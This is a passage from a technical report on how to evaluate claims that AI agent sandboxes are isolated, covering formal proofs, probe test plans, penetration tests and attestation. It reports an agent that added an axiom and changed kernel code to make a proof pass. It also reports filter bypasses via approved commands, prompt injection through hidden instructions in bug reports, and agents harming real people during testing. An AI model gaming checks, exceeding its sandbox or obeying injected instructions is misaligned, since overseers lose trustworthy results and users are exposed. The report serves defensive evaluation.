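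The proofs also don't cover every configuration of seL4. Confidentiality holds between the scheduling domains a designer sets up, but not between arbitrary threads. The theorems also differ by processor, and the seL4 project announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only after those for correctness and integrity. The unverified configurations include multicore operation and Intel's virtualisation extensions, both of which a typical microVM server would need. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a sandbox runs on seL4 even if the proofs don't apply to its configuration.

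### AWS's hypervisor

AWS has verified part of a commercial hypervisor, the software that runs a cloud provider's virtual machines. It moved the enforcement of isolation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, written in Rust. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which machines to create and when to run them, but it must call the engine for any operation that touches a customer's memory. Developers of agent runtimes could use the same design, because a filter that only enforces decisions is much easier to verify than a runtime that also makes them.

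According to Amazon Science, the models and proofs come to 330,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, comparable in scale to seL4. The proofs address confidentiality, integrity, functional correctness, memory safety and freedom from run-time errors. They assume that the Rust compiler is correct. seL4 avoids the equivalent assumption about its C compiler on platforms covered by its binary proof.

AWS's descriptions of what the proofs cover differ. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced that the component behaves as specified "for all operations". *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) claimed "No logical errors in isolation enforcement". *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi), written when the product became generally available, said that the verification covers the requests for starting, running and tearing down a virtual machine.

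The most precise account is a conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues on the verification team. It lists as verified the core machine-management requests, power management, various utility requests and some of the handling of memory faults and similar events. The team had yet to verify the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and of the virtual interrupt controller. Few customers would take "all operations" to mean only those the team had specified, though that may have been the intended meaning. An evaluator should use the narrower list, especially because the engine also controls access to devices.

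None of these theorems is about Firecracker, the monitor that AWS uses for its agent code interpreter. Wilson mentions Firecracker in the slides under the heading "Same Rigor, Broader Impact", but claims only that AWS took the same "security-first approach" to it. A full proof of Firecracker would probably not have caught the open name lookups in Sandbox mode, because the attack that used them did not break out of a virtual machine.

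### Proofs about agent software

Several projects from 2026 apply these methods to agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system. The engine records the command's system calls and translates them into abstract actions, such as copying a file or uploading it to a particular host. It keeps or discards the results according to a policy written in Lean. Because the engine tracks where sensitive data has gone, it can allow an agent to upload a harmless report but block the same command after the agent has copied a secret into that report.

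Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that no permissive rule can override a required denial. Their theorems start from the abstract actions, so they do not cover the translation from system calls into those actions. They tested the translation instead, by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in randomly chosen ways and checking whether the policy engine reached the expected decision.

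In benchmark tests, Tether blocked every attack for which it could trace all the actions involved. It also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. It cannot follow data through a background service or a database, though it can block such interactions entirely. An evaluator should therefore start with the translation, because a correct policy engine will allow a forbidden upload if the upload is not reported to it.

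*LEANGUARD* (2026) places a check between the model and its tools and proves that the checking procedure matches the formal meaning of the policy. On a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none. Even with the proof, generated code remains a blind spot, as it usually is for checks at the tool call. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) draws an unusually clear line between what Lean has checked and the assumptions needed to apply the result to a deployed system, such as the assumption that the kernel's monitoring hooks miss nothing.

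A more complete proof covers xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its binary against a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. They added a simple sandbox that blocks six system calls, including those for opening and deleting files. Their theorem implies that no program in the sandbox can modify a file unless it inherited access to one that was already open. However, they have not proved noninterference, so one process might still leak data to another. The storage-only claim would also require a proof of noninterference.

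### What AI agents have done to the cost

AI agents wrote most of the xv6 proof, which took 102 days, including building the verification framework. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long for a kernel of 6,657 lines, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) reports a similar project, a small JavaScript engine that compiles programs as they run. Agents directed by one researcher wrote the engine and proved that, in a model of a Linux process, its binaries never crash on any input. This took four weeks and 485,000 lines of Lean for about 6,500 lines of C. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions spent five weeks on a chain of proofs from application code down to a processor design.

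Ebner thinks writing 75 lines of proof for each line of code is too much work for people but practical for agents. That seems right, although nobody has had people and agents prove the same theorem to measure how much work agents save. A network filter for an agent runtime could well be smaller than any of these systems, so the work of writing a proof is no longer a convincing reason to rule one out.

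The work left to humans is difficult. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency. When a task was badly framed, agents kept adding lemmas without getting closer to a result. A developer without verification experts might therefore end up with a very large proof of an unhelpful theorem.

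For runtimes with weekly releases, the work of updating a proof may matter more than the work of writing the first one. Ebner's experience is encouraging. Between 10 and 17 November 2026, the agents added objects, a garbage collector and several compiler optimisations, and merged each feature only once the proof covered it.

Agents can also cheat. One agent was asked to prove that a function in xv6's file system was correct. It changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. The axiom hid a bug that the agent had not noticed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's build system now lists every axiom that the main theorem depends on, and an evaluator should ask for such a list.

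### Bugs that survive a proof

SafeJIT had two bugs that a finished proof did not reveal. The engine writes new machine code while it runs, and on a RISC-V processor it must then call the operating system to clear out old instructions. The C code did not handle a failure of this call, so the processor could run stale code. The engine also stored memory addresses in 48 bits and would have cut short the longer addresses that some versions of Linux can use.

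The proof had passed because the formal model contained the same mistakes as the code. It left out the instruction cache and assumed that all addresses were short. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems in minutes. Once the agents had corrected the formal model, the proofs failed, and the failures showed which code needed fixing.

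As with requirements and tests, someone other than the runtime's authors should review the model. A second AI system can do a first review with little effort, but if it found no problems, that would be only weak evidence that the model is correct. For the storage-only claim, the reviewer can check that the model includes every exit route identified in the security risk assessment. The reviewer should then examine where verified code depends on something unverified, such as the resolver, the program that reads the settings, or the host's network software.

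Models also need testing against real equipment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, and proved that their model allowed each result they observed. During the project, they found a bug even in the official RISC-V model. A developer could similarly record how a real network filter handles unusual requests and confirm that the filter's model allows that behavior.

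### What an evaluator should ask for

A developer who cites a proof should be able to answer four questions.

| Question | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which theorem? | The exact statement, and whether it covers integrity, confidentiality or only crashes | SafeJIT's theorem rules out crashes, but does not by itself rule out writing to the wrong object |
| Which source version? | The exact revision, processor and build settings | seL4's theorems differ between platforms |
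| Which assumptions? | Axioms, hardware model, unverified code and required configuration | seL4 publishes its list |
| Who can rerun the proof? | Access to the code, the proofs and the right versions of the tools | The xv6 proofs are public, while AWS plans to let third parties inspect its own |

*PerMIT* (2026), a paper on the persistent memory of AI agents, includes a scope statement that other developers could copy. The statement lists the versions of Lean and its mathematical library, the command for repeating the check, and the results proved only on paper. Confirming that the binary in use matches the proved source is a separate task.

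Rerunning a proof takes computing time but little expertise, and it confirms only that the theorem follows from the definitions. An evaluator can learn more by deliberately breaking the code, for example by removing the resolver check from the network filter, updating the model to match and rerunning the proof. The proof should then fail. If it still succeeds, the theorem does not depend on that check, and the developer has not proved that name lookups are closed.

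## Testing the isolation of a running system

Unlike a proof, a test uses the running system, with its real settings, host and network, so it can expose a route out of the sandbox that the engineers' formal model omitted. Testing is also one of the few ways outsiders can check a hosted service whose code they cannot read. But a test covers only what somebody tried, and a probe that fails because it is broken looks much like one that the sandbox blocked.

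### Planning the probes

The evaluator first lists every channel through which data could enter or leave the sandbox, including unintended ones. A channel may be open in one configuration and closed in another, so the evaluator then pairs each channel with every combination of network mode and permissions that the sandbox can have.

Suppose version 4.2 of the example runtime has three network modes. In storage-only mode, code can reach one named bucket. Private-network mode adds the customer's internal machines, while open mode adds the public internet instead. The sandbox can run under a narrow role, which may use only the named bucket, or a broad role, which may use every bucket in the customer's account. With 12 channels, the plan has 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells, and each needs an expected result. These are the 36 cells for the broad role:

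| Channel | Storage-only | Private network | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named bucket | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The customer's other buckets | Block | Block | Allow |
| A stranger's bucket on the same service | Block | Block | Allow |
| An outside web server | Block | Block | Allow |
| Name lookups to an outside server | Block | Block | Allow |
| Other kinds of traffic to an outside server | Block | Block | Allow |
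| A site reached by redirect from the storage service | Block | Block | Allow |
| The cloud metadata service | Block | Block | Block |
| The customer's internal machines | Block | Allow | Block |
| Files and sockets on the host | Block | Block | Block |
| Other sandboxes, including earlier sessions | Block | Block | Block |
| Sandbox data in the runtime's own logs and uploads | Block | Block | Block |

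The narrow role changes one entry, because in open mode the storage service should refuse access to the customer's other buckets. Across both roles, 53 probes should fail and 19 should succeed.

Testing both roles is useful in storage-only mode even though the expected results are identical. Under the narrow role, the storage service would refuse a request for the customer's payroll bucket even if the network filter let it through. The broad role permits that request, so a refusal under that role is evidence that the filter works.

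The evaluator should derive the expected results from the security target and write them down before running any tests. Otherwise a developer can describe any leak as intended behaviour, as AWS did with its unrestricted DNS lookups.

Channel lists tend to leave out the runtime's own traffic. *AI Agent Governance* (Roy and Narang, 2026) describes how a researcher known as Cereblab intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, a command-line coding agent. While the agent worked on a 12 GB code repository, a background process uploaded the repository to Google's cloud storage. About 5.1 GiB had left the machine when the researcher stopped recording, and the upload was still running. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, which included files the agent had been told not to read. A test plan limited to what sandboxed code can reach would have missed the upload.

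Test plans also often overlook timing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two flaws, since patched, in how Claude Code opened a project. Before the user had agreed to trust the project, one flaw could run its code and the other could send out data such as API keys. A tester who began probing after that agreement would have missed both. The plan therefore needs probes during start-up, shutdown and updates as well as normal operation.

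The evaluator must test at least the shipped default and the recommended configuration. The developer's claim usually applies to the recommended configuration, but many customers run the default, which in OpenClaw and Nanobot leaves the sandbox off. For the default, the evaluator should install the product and change nothing, because selecting the supposed default values by hand could hide a setting that the installer fails to apply.

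### Probing from inside and recording from outside

For each cell, the evaluator runs a small program in the sandbox that tries to exchange a harmless, unique marker through the channel. The evaluator should start the program directly rather than ask a language model to run it, so that a refusal by the model is not mistaken for isolation. An instrument outside the runtime's control records what arrives. This can be a server on the internet, a traffic recorder on the network beyond the host, or a monitor in the host's kernel.

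| Result inside the sandbox | Record outside | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Nothing arrived | The sandbox blocked the channel, if the probe and recorder both work |
| Error | The marker arrived | The channel is open, and the code cannot see that it is |
| Success | The marker arrived | The channel is open |
| Success | Nothing arrived | Something nearer than the destination answered, or the recorder failed |

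AWS's Sandbox mode belonged in the second row when BeyondTrust first tested it.

The first row also fits a test where the probe has a typing error or the recorder is switched off. Every blocked result therefore needs a positive control, which is a run of the same probe in conditions where it should succeed. Open mode provides one for most of the outside channels in the plan. If a lookup reaches the evaluator's server in open mode but not in storage-only mode, the filter is the likely reason. Repeating the control after the test shows that the recorder was still working at the end.

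Four channels should be blocked in every mode, so the evaluator has to create the control. The metadata probe can run on the host, outside the sandbox, where the service should respond. For files left by earlier sessions, the evaluator can place a marked file in a new session and confirm that the probe finds it. If the developer can supply a test copy with a protection removed, the probe should succeed on that copy.

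Cereblab's recording shows why markers are useful. The researcher had planted fake secrets in the repository, and they appeared in readable form in the captured traffic. This established what was being uploaded, whereas a byte count would have shown only that something was. The recorder also has to keep running after the sandboxed program finishes, because a runtime may send its logs or crash reports later.

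A hosted service is harder to observe from outside. Cereblab could intercept everything that Grok Build sent because the program ran on the researcher's own machine. When an agent runs on a cloud provider's machines, an evaluator can record the data that reaches the evaluator's own servers but cannot see data sent elsewhere. Unless the provider allows a recorder on its network, the certificate should state that nobody monitored traffic to other destinations.

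Singh and colleagues add that a containment claim needs a record that the relevant control was active during the test. They also warn that controls which depend on the same clock, sensor or source of authority can fail together. In a runtime, one administrator account might control both the filter and the log that records whether the filter was on. An attacker who takes over that account would compromise both.

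### What a clean result supports

If a channel fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, although it works badly for very few trials.

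| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that fails three times, the most that Pirch and colleagues tried, could still succeed more than half the time.

Running 300 trials in each of the 72 cells takes 21,600 probes, or six hours at one probe per second. But if every cell had a failure rate of 1%, about 5% of them, or three or four cells, would still pass all 300 trials. To be 95% confident that all 72 failure rates are below 1%, a cautious evaluator would need about 724 trials per cell without a failure.

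The independence of the trials matters more than these refinements. If a filter always treats the same request the same way, repeating that request 300 times amounts to a single trial. The evaluator has to vary the destination, format, size and timing. Repetition is useful when the outcome depends partly on chance, for example when two processes race or when a language model's output determines what runs.

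The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the inputs the system will face. Suppose a filter mishandles one form of address in ten million. A random sample of 300 forms has about a 0.003% chance of including the faulty one, but an attacker who finds it in the source code will use it on the first attempt. The 1% limit therefore applies only to inputs chosen the way the evaluator chose them.

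A failure rate just below 1% would not support the storage-only claim, because an attacker who can retry 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean run of probes is good evidence that the filter is switched on and handles ordinary traffic correctly, but it does not show that the filter cannot be bypassed. That claim requires either a proof or a serious attempt by skilled people to find an input that the probes missed.

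Published results need the same caution. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on confining agents' actions cites a sandbox whose designers reported intercepting 100% of high-risk commands in their own evaluation. It also cites an access-control system that reduced attackers' success from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. Readers can't interpret either result without knowing how many different attacks the researchers tried and whether the attackers could adapt to the defence.

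### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

In a penetration test, specialists look for a way in and change their approach as they learn about the system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research conducted in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether commercial agents, with their stricter coding standards and security reviews, have the same weaknesses as open-source ones.

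One product was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in code stored on GitHub. The testers considered attacks by contributors, who could only read the code and report problems, and by owners, who could also change it. They had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the assistant in an isolated environment. They say that access to the source code made their work faster but was not necessary, because a determined attacker could infer much the same information from outside.

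The assistant had a tool for running system commands, restricted by a list of approved commands and a list of forbidden options. Both kinds of attacker could bypass this filter and run code of their choice, because some approved commands had little-known features for starting other programs. From the container, the testers could then reach their own server on the internet and internal cloud storage that held copies of other subscribers' repositories.

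The other product let users build their own agents. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user and checked whether the platform gave that user access to anything beyond the agent's intended scope. Running code was a normal feature, so they concentrated on the container it ran in. Its outgoing connections were unrestricted and its system calls barely restricted. It held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and its storage persisted between sessions, so one user could have found another's files. The language model identified one requested program as possibly unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature let users run their own tools without involving the model.

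A table of planned probes would have included most of these isolation failures. Open outgoing connections, reachable internal storage and files left from earlier sessions each correspond to a row in the plan for version 4.2, and a competent engineer could have checked them in a day or so. But getting past the command filter required knowing or discovering what each approved command could do. It makes sense to run the planned probes first, so that expensive specialists do not spend time on failures those probes would find.

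The team behind the bug-fixing assistant reasoned that by tagging a report for the agent, users were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a report could contain an attacker's hidden instructions, which the agent read and the user never saw. The developers had also trusted their existing cloud infrastructure because it hosted other applications safely. Its monitoring did not flag the testers' activity, which came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. An evaluator should therefore check whether anyone noticed the test, as well as whether it succeeded.

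Two products are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and Eykholt and colleagues do not report how many hours or attempts the tests took. They also tried to judge whether agent security had improved since 2025, but the comparison is weak because it relies on a design review of OpenClaw, which is open source and was not one of the products tested. The tests do undermine the assumption that a company's internal review can replace attacking the finished product.

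### Grading the evidence and scoring the sandbox

To judge how well test results support a particular claim, Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu propose grading the evidence on 15 dimensions. Several, such as the realism of sensors and motors, are meant for robots and vehicles. The most relevant to an agent runtime are containment, observability, reproducibility, the realism of the network, the quality of the attacks and whether outsiders can audit the records.

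Each dimension is graded Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, or marked Unclear, which counts as Absent when someone relies on the claim. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because they would imply more precision than the evidence usually has. A Strong grade for containment requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene. A plausible boundary that is only documented earns at most Moderate.

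One of their worked examples is an agent that performs well on tasks with sandboxed tools. The records of its actions are complete and repeatable, so observability and reproducibility are rated Strong. Evidence that permission controls would contain the agent when it uses real accounts is rated Absent. Under the rule that a claim is no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence, the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts is also rated Absent. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that the agent can complete tasks with the tools and permissions in the test.

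An evaluator who had run all 21,600 probes on version 4.2 might reach a similar result. Observability and reproducibility could be Strong, but if no skilled attacker had tried the system, the attack dimension would be Weak, and so would the support for the storage-only claim. Another 20,000 scripted probes would not raise either grade. Singh and colleagues describe relying on more probes as mistaking quantity for coverage. Their grades still depend on judgement, and they assigned the grades in their own examples, so a certificate that uses this method should publish the reason for each grade.

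Other proposals score the sandbox itself. In the opinion article *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* tries to fill the gap by scoring 18 products, including Docker Sandbox, Claude Code and Devin, on each layer of defence. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which presents the method as instructions for an AI model, lists seven layers of defence, seven kinds of threat and three dimensions: strength, granularity and portability. This is a useful checklist for buyers, and separate scores for each layer are better than a single total. A sandbox with six excellent layers and an open lookup channel still fails the storage-only claim, and an average would hide that.

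The scores are less useful as evidence of isolation. The first version is marked as awaiting community review, and its author invites anyone who disagrees with a score to change it, including people who work on the products. This makes errors easier to correct, but it also lets vendors help set their own scores. A product could also get credit for a control that rarely works, such as a list of forbidden commands. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

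Commercial interests are common in this field. Roy and Narang's advice to test an agent's guardrails appeared on the blog of Docker, which sells sandboxes and the controls they demonstrate. Amiet (2026) compares four products in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, written for Kudelski Security, which sells security services. IT Brief Australia reports that the testing company NSS Labs worked with F5, which sells security products, to develop a test framework for a related type of product, filters on model inputs and outputs. NSS Labs' chief technology officer called security claims without rigorous, repeatable tests "just empty promises". He is right, but his company benefits if buyers agree, and a vendor that helps design a test can steer it towards what its own products do well.

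A more informative score than "9 out of 10" would list the cells tested, the results, the version, the configuration and the date, so that another laboratory could repeat the test and check the result. An example is "Storage-only mode, version 4.2, default settings: 24 of 24 cells as expected on 1 December".

### One-off tests, continuous probes, bounties and AI attackers

No single kind of testing covers both known and unknown routes past the isolation, and the kinds differ a good deal in how much effort they take.

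| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-off penetration test | Specialists' time, again for every repeat | Changes made after the test |
| Continuous probes | Building the probes and controls, then little more | Channels missing from the list |
| Bug bounty | A payment for each accepted finding, and staff to check reports | Flaws outside the rules, or in parts that attract no researchers |
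| AI-run testing | Computing time, safe containment and people to check the results | Flaws beyond the model's ability or outside its instructions |

A daily lookup probe of AWS's Sandbox mode would have revealed within a day that AWS had withdrawn its first fix. Ready-made tools can make such probes easier to set up. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* tests AI sandboxes, and Rashidi describes SandboxEval, which checks an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. The developer or operator can run these probes, but a certification body should also run some of its own without warning, since an operator who recognises the test traffic could treat it differently.

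Bounties attract people whom the developer would never have hired, but the rewards vary widely. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, one flaw in OpenAI's Codex earned $40,000, whereas AWS gave a $100 gift card for the lookup flaw. The contest paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 previously unknown flaws, or about $27,600 each. A bounty programme that offers low rewards and receives few reports is therefore weak evidence that a product is secure.

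The rules of a bounty or contest also determine what evaluators can learn from it. Pwn2Own required an attack on a coding agent to work through ordinary use and to cross a security boundary. It excluded attacks that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes". This kept out trivial entries, but it also left no prize for showing that an unsafe mode was easy to turn on by mistake. Several entries against Claude Code and Codex duplicated flaws that the vendors already knew about. Duplicates can be mildly reassuring, because when independent teams keep finding the same flaws, there may be few easy ones left. But they also show that customers were using products with known, unfixed flaws, so an evaluator should ask for the list of open reports.

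AI attackers come closest to a penetration test cheap enough to run on every release. Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, which a fixed set of probes cannot do. A failed AI attack needs a positive control, just as a failed lookup does, so the evaluator can plant a known flaw in a copy of the runtime and check whether the model finds it. If the model misses the flaw, its failure to escape from the real product is weak evidence that the product is isolated. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which leading models found container weaknesses that researchers had introduced on purpose.

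Such tests can harm outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. An evaluator testing whether a sandbox leaks therefore needs a second barrier around it, and the outside recorder must sit between the sandbox and that barrier.

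In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on this problem titled *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends limiting the agent's permissions, using short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, and testing the emergency shutdown. The guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards, and the misconfigured environments at Irregular would support that warning.

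The November guidance explicitly excludes production environments, so a developer cannot cite compliance with it as evidence that a commercial runtime is isolated. In July, ASD (2026) had recommended that organisations isolate agents in use and conduct regular red teaming, adversarial testing and security assessments. Regular testing is a sensible minimum for a product that changes every week, but the recommendation lets the organisation choose the interval. A developer of an agent runtime could reasonably run the planned probes on every release and bring in penetration testers whenever a change affects the filter, the resolver or the process that decides what runs in the sandbox.

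## Showing that the runtime in use is the one that was evaluated

A proof, a traceability table or a clean run of probes applies to one version of a runtime in one configuration. A customer who reads that version 4.2 passed its evaluation still has to find out whether the service is running version 4.2 with the same settings. Customers who install the software themselves can compare their copy with the one the laboratory examined. Customers of a hosted service have no copy to compare, so they need evidence from the operator that they can check from outside the service.

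### From the source code to the running machine

The evidence that the runtime in use is the one that was evaluated relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. Two people can therefore confirm they have the same file by comparing hashes.

Evaluators mostly read source code, but machines run a binary that a compiler produces from it. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary. If the build is reproducible, the laboratory can build version 4.2 itself and publish the binary's hash. A build is not reproducible if, for instance, the compiler writes the date into the file. Two builds of the same source can then have different hashes, which makes it hard to tell a harmless difference from a hidden change.

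The developer signs the release with a private key. The signature shows who released the software, but the developer could also sign a second version with a weaker filter and supply it to a single customer. A public log makes this harder to hide. The developer records the hash of every release in a log that allows additions but no deletions, and the customer's software rejects any release that isn't there. Somebody still has to read the log, because the customer's software would accept a bad release if the developer had logged it.

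So far, the customer knows what the developer released but not what a particular machine is running. In a measured boot, the machine hashes its software before running it and stores the result, called the measurement, where that software cannot change it. The processor then uses a key certified by the manufacturer to sign a report containing the measurement. This signed report is the attestation.

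Finally, the client (the customer's software) compares the reported measurement with that of the evaluated version before it sends any data. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for WhatsApp's message summaries, which an AI model writes on Meta's servers. When a server starts, it creates a new cryptographic key pair inside a protected virtual machine, and the processor includes the public key in the attestation. The app checks that the same key secures its connection. Without this check, an impostor could pass on a genuine attestation from an honest server and receive the messages itself.

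The client has to check several other things, and they are easy to get wrong. Two audits found problems in WhatsApp's system before its launch, one by Bakos Lang and colleagues and another described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

| What the client has to check | What could have happened without the check |
|---|---|
| The log entry for the software is recent | An attacker could have kept using an old release with known flaws |
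| The attestation is new and made for this connection | An attacker who broke into a server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely |
| The manufacturer's certificate confirms the firmware's patch level | Old, compromised firmware could have passed as up to date |
| The processor is one of the operator's own | An attacker could have used a genuine processor after tampering with it |

### What a matching measurement leaves open

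A matching measurement shows which code the machine loaded, but that code may still have flaws. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too large for a phone, and the user's device first checks that the server runs only software that Apple has published. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the published program that sets up these servers. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights, and the researcher used this to redirect the server's telemetry to an outside machine. The device's check could not have revealed the flaw because the flawed program was part of the official release.

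A measurement can also leave out settings. WhatsApp's servers loaded a file of settings after the processor had taken the measurement. Trail of Bits explains that a malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to load extra code, such as a program that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The measurement also didn't cover the tables that describe a server's hardware, so the host could have listed fake devices with access to protected memory. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and verifies the tables during the measured boot.

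Trail of Bits concludes that a protected system must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as hostile. For the storage-only claim, the most important data of this kind is the list of approved destinations. If the network filter reads that list from an unmeasured file, an administrator can add a destination and every check will still pass. The developer can avoid this by building the list into the measured software or including its hash in the attestation.

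Agent runtimes pose a further problem because a sandbox confines untrusted code, whereas WhatsApp's protected virtual machine runs trusted code and keeps the operator out. The storage-only claim depends on the filter, the resolver and the virtual machine monitor, which are all outside the sandbox, so an attestation of the sandbox's own virtual machine is little evidence for it. The operator has to attest the machine that runs those components. Even then, the measurement does not show that all the sandbox's traffic goes through the attested filter, so the customer needs other evidence of that.

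Attestation also relies on the processor to keep its signing key secret. An attacker who extracted the key from one genuine processor could sign a report with any measurement. Trail of Bits points to recently published physical attacks on the relevant features of both AMD and Intel processors, and notes that AMD's threat model does not fully cover such advanced attacks. Operators therefore have to protect against these attacks with physical security and lists of trusted processors.

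Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks on WhatsApp's servers improbable if the client accepted only processors that Meta owned. They reasoned that an attacker would need physical access, custom tools, advanced skills and time to experiment. Published methods reduce the skill and time needed, so their August 2025 judgement may already be too optimistic. A list of trusted processors also offers little protection if the operator is the attacker, because the operator has physical access to every processor on the list.

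### What outside reviewers could examine

Few customers can examine a cloud service in this detail, so several operators have hired outsiders to do it or published material for researchers. The best-documented examples involve similar claims about who can reach a customer's data, though none is an agent runtime. NCC Group, a British security consultancy, carried out three of the reviews. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote the one on WhatsApp. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of their report, covers the hardware and software beneath AWS's virtual machines. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's service for running phone users' AI requests on its servers.

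| Service | Claim | Access | Findings | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS staff cannot log in to the hosts or read customers' data | Interviews, design documents and shared screens | No gaps in the design | Implementation, hands-on tests, hypervisor, firmware, Nitro hardware cards and physical security |
| Google Private AI Compute | User data serves only the user's request, and nobody can extract it | 100 person-days, with documents, code and help from staff | 11 findings: three medium, four low and four informational | The AMD-based protected platform and the phone apps |
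| WhatsApp message summaries | Meta cannot read the messages | 115 person-days, mostly reading source code, with some tests in development environments | 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end | The services of Cloudflare, Fastly, AMD and Nvidia, and software dependencies |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Servers run only published software and keep no user data | Researchers can run the server software in a virtual machine | The flaw that Sentry described | Apple's production machines |

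Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. Four of these are claims that no route to something exists, such as the claim that employees have no mechanism for logging in to a host. Interviews and documents can establish that the designers did not provide such a route. They are much weaker evidence that nobody left one open by accident, because a forgotten route would be missing from them too. Redford and Kuan acknowledge this limitation and do not vouch that the implementation matches the design.

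The exclusions were less visible when AWS described the result to customers. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, a post on AWS's blog, Liguori wrote that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". He quoted the conclusion, including its opening words, "As a matter of design", and referred readers to the report for the scope, but he did not mention that the reviewers had tested nothing. In a later post, AWS credited NCC Group with independently validating the company's approach. A relying party who read only that sentence could easily assume that somebody had examined the hypervisor.

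Google's reviewers looked much more closely, spending 64 of their 100 person-days on individual components and reading the full code of the server that receives users' requests. They found that the phone trusts a public key built into its software instead of comparing measurements itself. Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing tasks, checks each server's attestation before the server can use the matching private key. This protects users well against a rogue employee, but Anderson and colleagues state that Google as an organisation could still expose the data, for example by making Borg Prime approve a modified server.

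They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. That seems right, but Google could make it harder to use the power unnoticed. It already publishes hashes of the server software in a ledger, but at the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could check whether anyone had compromised the components. An auditor following the written instructions would have accepted a signature made with any key, because the instructions did not explain how to tell which keys were valid. It was also unclear whether some security settings were in packages that the log did not track. Google has said it plans to let outsiders verify more over time.

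The reviewers briefly checked more than 370 dependencies on other internal services to see whether data might leave through them, which bears directly on the storage-only claim. Google's team acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the access lists that govern those connections. The lists therefore limit accidents by trusted software but would not confine untrusted code in a sandbox.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) required that users and researchers be able to verify the privacy guarantees independently. NCC Group's reviewers had enough access to reach high confidence, but that access included source code that the public cannot see. They wrote that full verification would require open source code, reproducible builds and attestation of every file. Trail of Bits also found that full reproducibility was still difficult to achieve. The code was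 changing during NCC Group's review, so the version that Meta launched may differ from the one reviewed.

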